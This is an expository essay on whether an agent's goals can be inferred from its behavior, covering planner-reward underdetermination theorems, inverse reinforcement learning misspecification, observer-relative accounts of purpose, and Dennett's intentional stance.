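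The three degenerate pairs have nearly the shortest programs of any compatible pair. The shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R) can produce the policy π with one added instruction that applies p to R. A few more lines can define a planner that always returns π and pair it with a reward of zero, which gives the indifferent pair. The greedy pair instead needs a reward that checks whether an action matches π, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. Negating that reward and making the loop find the action with the lowest reward gives the anti-greedy pair. If these additions never take more than c bits, all three pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

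By a similar argument, every pair has a mirror image. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behavior exactly as well as (p, R). Adding or removing the two minus signs takes only a few bits, so the two pairs have descriptions of nearly equal length. Suppose the most sensible account of the cake eater is that they value their health but love the taste of cake and give in to temptation. In the mirror image, they want to be ill, dislike the taste of cake and systematically pursue the opposite of what they want.

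A difference of a few bits could still matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, ten bits give odds of about a thousand to one. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. Many control engineers write programs that minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, and a language built around minimizing could make the mirror image shorter. More observation can't change the odds, because both pairs predict the same behavior.

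The proofs need a condition on the language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair has an enormously long program. Occam's razor would then give the right answer. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the constructions above add at most c bits, and they leave the question of how small c should be to intuition. Ordinary languages very plausibly meet this condition, and only someone who already knew the right pair could design the language that favors it.

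Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner would normally have to check every action against the policy, but if it can read the reward's source code, it can recognize the code that checks for a match and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part.

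### The conjecture about reasonable pairs

This doesn't prove that Occam's razor picks a wrong pair, because the degenerate pairs are only close to the minimum length and a sensible pair might be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that *reasonable* pairs, those that agree with human judgments about rationality, are considerably longer than the minimum. They can't state this formally, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

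They give three arguments for it. One is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each kind of good, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never loses anything by their choices, and the anti-greedy pair implies that they lose one point at every step.

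Another argument is that judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their answers after hearing an argument. A division of behavior into planner and reward may therefore contain information about the person who made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of making this division without finding one.

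These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because the policy is complex too. If the brain combines something like a reward with something like a planner, the shortest program for the policy might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program, so they would be slightly longer.

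One could make the same argument about physics. A theory with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens is only slightly longer than the shortest theory that fits, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

The best reply is that a reasonable pair implies the policy and also which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Unless there is a simple way to calculate this extra information from the policy, a program that contains both must be longer than one that contains only the policy. But whether there is a simple way is the point in dispute, and the failure to find one so far is only modest evidence that none exists.

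The conjecture is more plausible if behavior doesn't come from a reward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue for this view, because theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximizes utility and a utility function for every context. In the paper's alternative theory, people complete patterns they have learned from their social surroundings, and rationality is one of the norms they can learn. Preferences result from this process instead of causing behavior. If that is right, the shortest program for a person's policy may contain nothing that corresponds to R, and any division into planner and reward would have to be added to it.

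The result about mirror images doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it is easy to avoid by assuming that people generally don't pursue the opposite of what they want. The three degenerate pairs can be excluded just as easily, but close relatives of them remain, such as one that treats a person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half, with a suitable reward for each. Excluding these takes further assumptions.

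### Normative assumptions

People judge one another's goals all the time and largely agree. For example, when people offer prices close to their social security numbers, almost everyone attributes this to anchoring bias rather than to a preference for paying those prices. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these priors *normative assumptions*.

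The conclusion follows if "observation" means watching behavior. But as Taylor noted, people don't have to learn their own goals by watching their own behavior. Someone who assumes that others are like them may therefore be relying on evidence about their own wants that isn't contained in anyone's policy.

In *normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong tests the assumption that people's expressions of regret are truthful. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. The assumption implies that they value the sword more, which rules out the possibility that they don't care about the gift and simply like saying these words on these occasions. But they could still be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails completely at lying.

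If the person can also try to get the sword, simplicity begins to help. Someone who repeatedly tries to get swords and then says they wanted them is probably rational, because the alternative explanations need a planner that works properly for some purposes and backward for others. But this only works if the regret is sincere, and a person may not be sincere when thanking a beloved relative for a present. Specifying when to trust expressions of regret makes the assumption more complicated, which removes much of the benefit of favoring simplicity.

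*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about asking people for their preferences directly. One could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing a few already requires a theory of what values are. The paper recommends stating such assumptions openly, which seems right wherever they come from.

### Is this Hume's gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of David Hume's argument that one can't conclude what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In both cases the conclusion needs a premise beyond the evidence, but that is true of any underdetermined inference, such as one from a footprint to a suspect. Hume's argument is about getting from facts of any kind to an "ought", whereas whether a person wants cake is a question of fact. If other facts, such as how the person's brain works, could settle that question, the missing premise would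 be an ordinary factual one.

Their appendix gives an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her call fits both explanations, even though the rewards are exact opposites. But if Alice were a program, one could read its code to see whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above one half or when it is below.

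This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong imagined a complete diagram of an agent with the labels erased. If knowledge and preferences both feed into action in the same way, someone restoring the labels could swap them. Daniel Filan objected that people have a richer notion of preference than "anything that affects decisions". Armstrong agreed, and said learning more about the structure of preferences would rule out more possibilities.

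The comparison with Hume works better if R stands for what a helper *ought* to pursue on someone's behalf. Calling anchoring a bias is then partly a judgment about how people should choose. Armstrong takes a view like this in the post about regret, where normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward. No further facts could then replace those assumptions, but only because the reward is normative by definition.

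### Learning the planner from data

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans might be able to learn this instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents on small grids. Some agents were optimal, while others were shortsighted, easily tempted, overconfident or too cautious, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the agents planned, then used it to infer which rewards would explain their behavior.

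The theorem makes this impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because an agent that always minimizes −R behaves just like one that always maximizes R. They therefore also assumed either that the program was given the agent's rewards in some of the tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, averaged over all the agents.

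| How the program got its planner | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The program that started from nothing inferred almost worthless rewards, but it predicted behavior best. When the walls of the grid moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started near optimal. One would expect this from the theorem, since a pair can predict behavior very well even when its reward gives no information about the agent's goals.

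The learned planners also did worse than an exact planning method when the agent was optimal, recovering about 87 percent of the possible reward compared with 98.1 percent. The exact method, which assumes optimality, recovered at least 87 percent for each type of biased agent without noise, but under 9 percent for an agent that was noisy but unbiased. In these small worlds, then, mistaking a biased agent for a rational one reduced the recovered reward far less than ignoring noise did.

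Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. They train a network on examples of behavior paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. They prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, its inferences become as good as the behavior allows. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, it came close to the maximum for every type of agent.

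They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm only gestured toward where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. In other tests the arm reached toward a systematically wrong place, in some cases the mirror image of the right one. The network still inferred nearly the right goal, because an observer who knows the rule behind the error can learn as much from a consistently wrong arm as from a correct one.

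The network could learn the rule because its training data included the true rewards, which came from the simulator. With people, someone would have to supply the true rewards, which would require normative assumptions. The behavior must also come from the same distribution in training and in use, so a network trained on people who mean what they say may fail on people who are being polite.

### How wrong the assumed planner can be

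Any planner an observer assumes for a person will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. A wrong assumption can easily make an observer mistake a weakness for a desire. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes the delay to impatience instead of poor estimation might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

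*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks at the same problem in a driving task. A driver with limited attention may fail to notice a patch of ice and drive over it. A method that assumes unlimited attention can explain this by adding a reward for driving over ice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a rational person can also look irrational. Someone choosing between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An observer who assumes that every pair of options has a ranking will mistake this for noise. A person may also still be learning, but most methods treat the policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) doesn't assume that the policy is fixed or that the agent is noisily optimal.

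Skalse and Abate first asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) how much error an observer must remove. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate showed that assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the agent takes its best actions most often. A dieter who wants salad but eats cake six days a week would not meet this condition.

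In their later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error using a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one is the negative of the other. They prove that if the assumed planner responds continuously to the reward, as Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners do, even a tiny error in the policy can lead to almost any error in the reward.

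Suppose a Boltzmann-rational customer with β = 1 values coffee at 30, tea at 20 and juice at 10. They order tea about once in 22,000 visits and juice almost never. If tea and juice traded values, the customer's behavior would hardly change, but an observer who confused the two would bring juice when the coffee ran out. An observer can even get the first choice wrong when someone is nearly indifferent. A person who values cake at 0.001 more than salad picks it 50.025 percent of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.975 percent of the time. Confusing these two people probably does little harm, because neither cares much, but the mistake about tea and juice matters more.

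Small errors in the assumed discount rate or transition law can also produce an error of half the maximum distance, for the same reason that an inferred reward may fail when either of them actually changes. This is a practical problem because studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of answers. Being wrong about β is harmless, however, because changing β only multiplies the reward by a positive number. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results, but the observer would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true reward.

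They also prove that, for the two noisy planners, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one if and only if the agent behaves as the assumed planner would with some reward near the true one. Villin and colleagues assume a similar condition, which covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task. They prove that, with enough data, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's mistaken version of the task would. So an observer can tolerate an error in the assumed planner if it amounts to a small change in the reward. But the observer can't tell from the policy alone whether the error is of this kind, because that would require knowing the true reward.

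## The view that purpose depends on the observer

Inferring a person's goals from behavior requires assumptions that the behavior doesn't supply. One response is that these assumptions are neither right nor wrong, because a system has a purpose only relative to the choices of someone who observes it. This view became established in second-order cybernetics, which grew from about 1970 out of the work of Wiener, Ashby and others. Researchers in this field treated observers as part of the systems they describe, and held that every description depends on the observer's point of view.

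### Stability and hidden goals

In *A Ship without a Rudder*, Ranulph Glanville argues from stability that purpose depends on the observer. A yacht sailing toward a buoy is stable if it keeps to its course despite the wind, and a thermostat is stable if it keeps a temperature nearly constant. Glanville argues that one can judge such stability only against a goal, since whether the yacht is holding its course depends on where it is supposed to be going.

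But a goal can serve as a point of reference only if it is stable too. A buoy that drifted would be no use for judging the yacht's course. Since stability requires a goal, Glanville concludes that every goal must have a goal of its own. The series may go on forever, or it may close in a circle, either because a goal is its own goal or because the goal and the system serve as goals for each other.

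Glanville then argues that if stability requires a goal, anyone who calls a system stable must assume that it has one, even if they can't see it. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the system "actually" has a goal inside, because an outside observer can't look inside. He adds that people can only talk about a thing if they can recognize it from one moment to the next, which is already a kind of stability. So they must assume a hidden goal in anything they can talk about, even if it seems to wander aimlessly.

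Glanville thinks that a goal depends on an observer even when it is in plain view, as when a yacht approaches a float in a bay. The distance between them shrinks, but an observer has to treat the yacht as a system and the float as its goal.

Glanville's argument makes goals even more widespread than Ashby's did, but mostly by definition, as he more or less admits. Its first premise is doubtful, because Ashby's test for stability involves a state, a disturbance and the system's own law of change, but no goal. Anyone can check that a cube returns to its face after a tilt of five degrees without deciding what the cube is for. The argument also changes the meaning of "stable". A cone balanced on its point is recognizable for as long as it stands, but it doesn't recover from disturbances. These objections don't affect Glanville's remark about the boat and the float, which concerns who assigns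 the roles and doesn't depend on stability.

### Four choices behind an ascription

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Abel, Barreto and colleagues give a more careful version of this view. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Following a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and others, they require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any one of these conditions requires an arbitrary choice. The four choices together make up a *frame*.

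In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, someone holding a stick may use it as part of their body or handle it as an object, so the boundary between agent and environment could go on either side of the stick. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. The choice of boundary can change which policy is optimal.

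A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. But whether something counts as an agent in a causal model can depend on which variables the model includes, as Abel and colleagues note, drawing on work by Zachary Kenton and others.

Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20". A rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether ascribing the goal is useful. Abel and colleagues count the choice of principle as part of the frame.

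Adaptation is similar. An ordinary thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes when the room cools. But it follows the same rule all winter, so by a stricter standard it doesn't adapt.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and leave an exact definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Their four claims vary in strength. Choosing a boundary means choosing which thing to ask about. Someone may weigh 70 kilograms without a stick and 71 with it, but this doesn't make weight relative to the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection, and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The thermostat example shows that "adapt" has two meanings, and whether the thermostat adapts has a definite answer under each. They claim only that two plausible sets of variables *sometimes* give different answers about the source of action,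 so there may be cases where all plausible sets agree. The claim about goals is the strongest, because the triviality results support it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by examining attempts to measure goal-directedness. Suppose we can predict a mouse's path through a maze very well by assuming that it wants cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze contains no cheese, no path is better than another for getting some, so even aimless wandering fits the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measurement shows how well a model fits a system and doesn't reveal an objective property of the system. *Agents Without Agency* makes a related argument from social science, that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer.

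An experimenter could answer some of the questions about the mouse by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which is weak evidence that the weights held no information about the task. As they acknowledge, the classifier may have been the wrong kind, and running the networks on both tasks would probably have shown which task each had learned.

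### From triviality to observer-relativity

The argument that these writers share can be set out in steps:

1. Every behavior fits some goal, and usually many.
2. Apart from how well a goal fits its behavior, nothing about a system makes one goal more its own than another.
3. So nothing about the system singles out one of the goals that fit equally well.
4. If nothing about the system singles out a goal, only an observer's choice can.
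5. So a system has a particular goal only relative to an observer's choice.

The utility construction proves premise 1 if anything can count as a goal. Premise 4 leaves out the possibility that the system has no goal, or has every goal that fits. Premise 4 would be true if people's choices determined a system's purpose, as they determine which city is a capital.

But the argument depends mostly on premise 2, which doesn't follow from the theorems. The theorems cover only how well goals fit behavior, and two goals that fit equally well might still differ in how they relate to the system's inner workings or its history.

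Glanville defends premise 2 by claiming that no one can examine the inside of a system without destroying it as a system. That may be true of some organisms, but anyone can open a thermostat while it runs. Abel and colleagues could give a better defense. Suppose someone opens the thermostat and finds the stored number 22. To conclude that 22 degrees is the goal, they must choose a criterion for what counts as a goal. They would also have to choose one if they looked to the thermostat's history, so every proposed remedy becomes another part of the frame.

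This defense can be used against any proposal, which is a reason to distrust it. All classification needs criteria. Whether a whale is a fish depends on what counts as a fish, but the whale breathes air however we define "fish". If needing a criterion made a property relative to observers, every property would be. So the defenders of premise 2 must explain why criteria for goals are more arbitrary than criteria for fish. The fact that everything has a goal under some criteria is only a reason to reject those criteria.

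### Velocity

The word "frame" comes from physics, where velocity depends on a frame but isn't arbitrary. If a train moves at 30 meters per second and a passenger walks forward at 1, the passenger moves at 1 meter per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Neither is the passenger's real speed, but choosing a frame fixes the speed. Adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one answer into the other, and people using either frame agree that the passenger moves past the seats at 1 meter per second.

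Abel and colleagues give no such conversion rule for agency. They could reply that the choice of frame is arbitrary in physics too, but that the answer is not arbitrary once the frame is chosen. If a system adapts whenever its output changes with its input, then it is a fact that an ordinary thermostat adapts. This is a good reply, but it makes the view much milder, because purpose would then depend on a frame but not on an observer. "Relative to this frame, the thermostat has this goal" would be true even if no one had ever thought of the frame, just as an empty train still moves relative to the track.

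A rule can convert some goals into others, as potential shaping does for "keep the room near 20" and "reduce the room's error". Similarly, one could treat all the rewards that fit a noisy planner as different frames, and their shared ranking of policies in a given environment as the fact that holds in every frame. No comparable rule connects the rock's goal of rolling downhill with its goal of convincing people that it is a rock.

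Glanville mentions relative motion, but he considers whether a goal is moving a much smaller question than how a goal can serve as a reference point at all. Physics suggests a way to stop his regress. One can say that the train moves at 30 meters per second relative to the track without first saying how the track is moving. Similarly, one can judge the yacht's course by the buoy without attributing a goal to the buoy.

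### The observer's own purposes

People usually have a purpose of their own when they ascribe one to something else. A biologist may call the heart a pump because she wants to explain how blood circulates. If purposes exist only relative to observers, her purpose requires another observer to ascribe it, whose own purpose requires a third, and so on. If she has her purpose without any other observer, then at least one system has a purpose of its own.

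Glanville answers that the yacht has a helmsman, who is also an observer, because no one can steer toward a buoy without watching it. People on shore see the helmsman as part of the yacht, but he sees himself as separate from it. He chooses the goal and doesn't need the people on shore. Observers can therefore appear inside the systems that other observers describe, and the series of observers can close in a circle just as the series of goals can. Glanville ends by listing what an observer can do when outside or inside a system and looking outward or inward. For an observer inside who looks inward, he writes only a question mark, because he thinks that outsiders can't speak about that case.

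The blank entry is consistent with his view, but it also raises a difficulty. Suppose the helmsman is heading for a harbor and the buoy happens to be on the way. Someone on shore who decides that the buoy is the goal seems to be mistaken. If that person is mistaken, the helmsman's goal doesn't depend on what an observer on shore chooses. If not, it is hard to see how the helmsman could choose a goal at all, since whether he has chosen the harbor would depend on another observer.

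Another answer is that ascribing a purpose doesn't require having one. A frame is a list of choices about boundaries, variables and criteria, and a simple program could apply it to one system after another. This stops the regress, but again the account no longer needs an observer.

One could also make an exception for minds and say that people have purposes of their own, while thermostats have only the purposes people give them. The philosopher John Searle makes a similar distinction in a parallel dispute about computation.

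### Rocks and walls that run programs

Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that minds have content intrinsically but computation is relative to observers. Computers work by manipulating symbols, and nothing in physics makes a physical state a symbol, or makes two states the same symbol. So people assign computations to physical systems rather than discover them there. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, quotes Searle's conclusion that computational states exist only "in the eyes of the beholder". Replacing "symbol" with "goal" gives an argument that purposes are relative to observers.

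Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Hilary Putnam had already argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for what follows each one. Chalmers (1996) explains the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock is observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. If s₁ to s₇ are its conditions in the seven successive minutes, we can define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the automaton does.

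Chalmers replies that an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it might have gone from s₃ to a condition that isn't on the list. And if the automaton has further states C and D, which it doesn't reach in these seven minutes, its rule covers them too, while Putnam's construction leaves them out.

Chalmers then admits that a system can meet these demands quite easily. Suppose it contains a clock that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they can stand for C, D, C, D. If someone had set the dial to 2, the system would have gone through C and D as the rule requires. Most physical systems contain something that can serve as a clock and something that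 can serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock, and every system with both implements every automaton that takes no input. To avoid this result, Chalmers turns to a different class of automata, where implementing any particular one puts a very strong constraint on the system.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to relying on what a system would have done. He defends only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton does on a particular run. Even if this is enough for his argument about minds, it isn't enough for goals, because a single run doesn't show what the system would do in other situations.

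Chalmers's reply helps less with goals than with programs. Putnam's construction copies only a single history, whereas the utility construction copies the whole policy and so already fits everything the system would do in other circumstances. To exclude it, one has to limit which goals are allowed, for instance by fixing a description of the outcomes in advance. Even a demanding account of computation may leave more than one answer. Shagrir examines cases in which one system implements several automata at once, so that its computation is underdetermined without being trivial.

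### Interpretations that must be consistent

Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo take a formal middle position, in which an observer chooses how to interpret a system but the system's workings limit the choice. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with beliefs, which it represents with an *interpretation map* ψ from each internal state of a machine to a probability distribution over some hidden state of the world. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new distribution must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for that input.

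One of their machines receives two kinds of input and stores only the difference between their counts. Suppose the inputs are coin tosses and the machine stores n, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as trying to find out whether the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, with odds of 2ⁿ in favor of 2/3. Each head doubles these odds and each tail halves them, as Bayes' rule requires. The observer could also choose 3/4 and 1/4, with odds of 3ⁿ. But no observer can consistently choose 2/3 and 1/2, because one head and one tail should reduce the odds to 8/9 of their original value, yet they return the machine to n = 0, where it started.

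Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the idea to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent seeks rewards without seeing the state of the world directly. The machine's beliefs must still follow Bayes' rule, and its actions must be optimal given those beliefs:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)) for every internal state m,

where ω(m) is the machine's action in state m and π* is an optimal policy for the POMDP. Biehl and Virgo call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent. If the coin machine bets on heads when n is positive and on tails when n is negative, it fits a reward for winning bets. If it does the opposite, it fits a reward for losing them.

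The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. A thermostat with a candle under its sensor can consistently believe that a freezing room is warm.

These conditions exclude some machines. One is a heater whose internal state jumps at random between "on" and "off", whatever its input. Either state can follow the same input, so under Bayes' rule both must correspond to the same belief. An optimal policy of this kind gives one action for each belief, but the heater acts differently in the two states, so no interpretation fits. Virgo and colleagues show more generally that a finite machine can have an interpretation with changing beliefs only if some of its transitions are impossible. This requirement is severe because almost any real device has a tiny chance of misfiring. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover approximate reasoning.

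However, every deterministic machine can meet the conditions. The observer can suppose that the hidden world is a copy of the machine's own workings, that the machine always knows the copy's state, and that the reward is 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. Even the random heater meets the conditions if the observer puts its source of randomness outside the boundary and treats the random signals as inputs, because the rest of the heater follows them deterministically. It then counts as an agent, though it flickers exactly as before. The heater is a clearer case of frame-dependence than Bohr's stick, although the two boundaries enclose different systems and the definition gives a definite answer for each.

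Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, apply a similar approach to keeping things within bounds. The observer first chooses a set of good states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The thermostat is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the thermostat and room together stay in the good set forever. They prove that the thermostat is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about the room according to which its goal is always satisfied. The theorem also covers a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with the clues.

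Virgo and colleagues' definition is perhaps the best argument for the observer's role. The thermostat and the room stay within bounds together, and the definition treats them alike apart from a modeling detail, so one could just as well say that the room regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues therefore think that an observer has to choose which part is the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to approaches of this kind because their conclusions may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. But Virgo and colleagues deny that the choice is arbitrary, since the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. They also suggest ways to do without the observer, such as studying every possible boundary and goal together, or treating an organism's survival as its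 basic goal.

An observer still can't use consistency to decide which interpretation to prefer. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only outward behavior and allow any combination of goal and believed environment. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and that every deterministic system has one that makes its behavior uniquely optimal. In that interpretation, the system believes that it will lose all chance of success if it ever deviates from its actual behavior. McGregor and colleagues call this result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it casts doubt on whether one could identify agents by testing behavior for special features. They doubt that anyone would find such an interpretation useful, but their framework provides no way to rank it below a more natural one.

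## The view that goal ascription only needs priors

McGregor and colleagues had no way to rank a natural interpretation of a system above a contrived one. Scientists constantly rank hypotheses that fit the same data, and they do it with priors. Suppose someone drops a ball and measures how far it has fallen, s, at ten times t₁ to t₁₀. If s = ½gt² fits all ten measurements, so does

s = ½gt² + c(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − t₁₀)

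for any number c, because the added term is zero at each of the ten times. These formulas can disagree about every other moment of the fall, and the measurements can't exclude any of them. Physicists choose the first one anyway, and nobody concludes that gravity exists only relative to an observer. Nobody concludes this about electrons either, although the evidence for electrons is also finite. On this view, the theorems about goals show only that ascribing a goal is an inference, which needs assumptions as all inferences do.

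### The lectern

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring on time. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to act on them. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this last strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

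This seems to allow ascribing goals to anything. Dennett's own example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. One can suppose that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that the ascription adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up a belief and a desire to match. Ascribing a goal to a chess player does help us predict moves. Many moves may be legal in a given position, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so someone who assumes the player wants to win can rule out most moves in advance.

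This answer seems to depend on what the predictor knows, which was Shah's complaint about laptops. Dennett considers a version that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement from physics alone. The Martians would have no use for the intentional stance, so it might seem that, from their point of view, people have no beliefs. Dennett replies that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". Martians who predicted the exact finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares would still miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

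The two answers don't fit together well. Anyone who adopted the intentional stance toward the lectern could predict its behavior, and Dennett dismissed that success because we already knew how the lectern would behave. Excluding the lectern without mentioning anyone's knowledge requires comparing the intentional description with other descriptions of the same behavior.

### Real patterns

Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* provides most of what this comparison needs. In it, he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a string of 1,000 zeros and ones that alternate except in ten places takes 1,000 bits to list. Specifying the ten exceptions takes about 78 bits, and the rule "alternate" takes a few more. This description is much shorter than the list, so the pattern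 is real despite the exceptions.

The lectern's behavior also contains a real pattern, which "it stays where it is" describes completely. Adding a belief about the civilized world only makes the description longer. The stockbroker's order is different because "she wants to buy 500 shares" covers a huge variety of movements that share no simple physical property. If ascribing a goal means claiming that the goal shortens the description, the claim is false of the lectern, so goal ascription is not trivial.

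Underdetermination remains on Dennett's view, since he accepts that two patterns can be equally real in the same data, for instance when one has a simpler rule and the other has fewer exceptions. In 1981 he had already allowed that two interpretations of a person might be about equally good and better than all others. He held that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has, and that this is itself an objective fact.

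He thought this would rarely matter with human beings, because a system with many connections to the world leaves room for few interpretations. An ordinary thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so little about it is specific to temperature. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, knew that Winnipeg is cold in December, and bought its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be hard to imagine another job it could do without changes to its insides.

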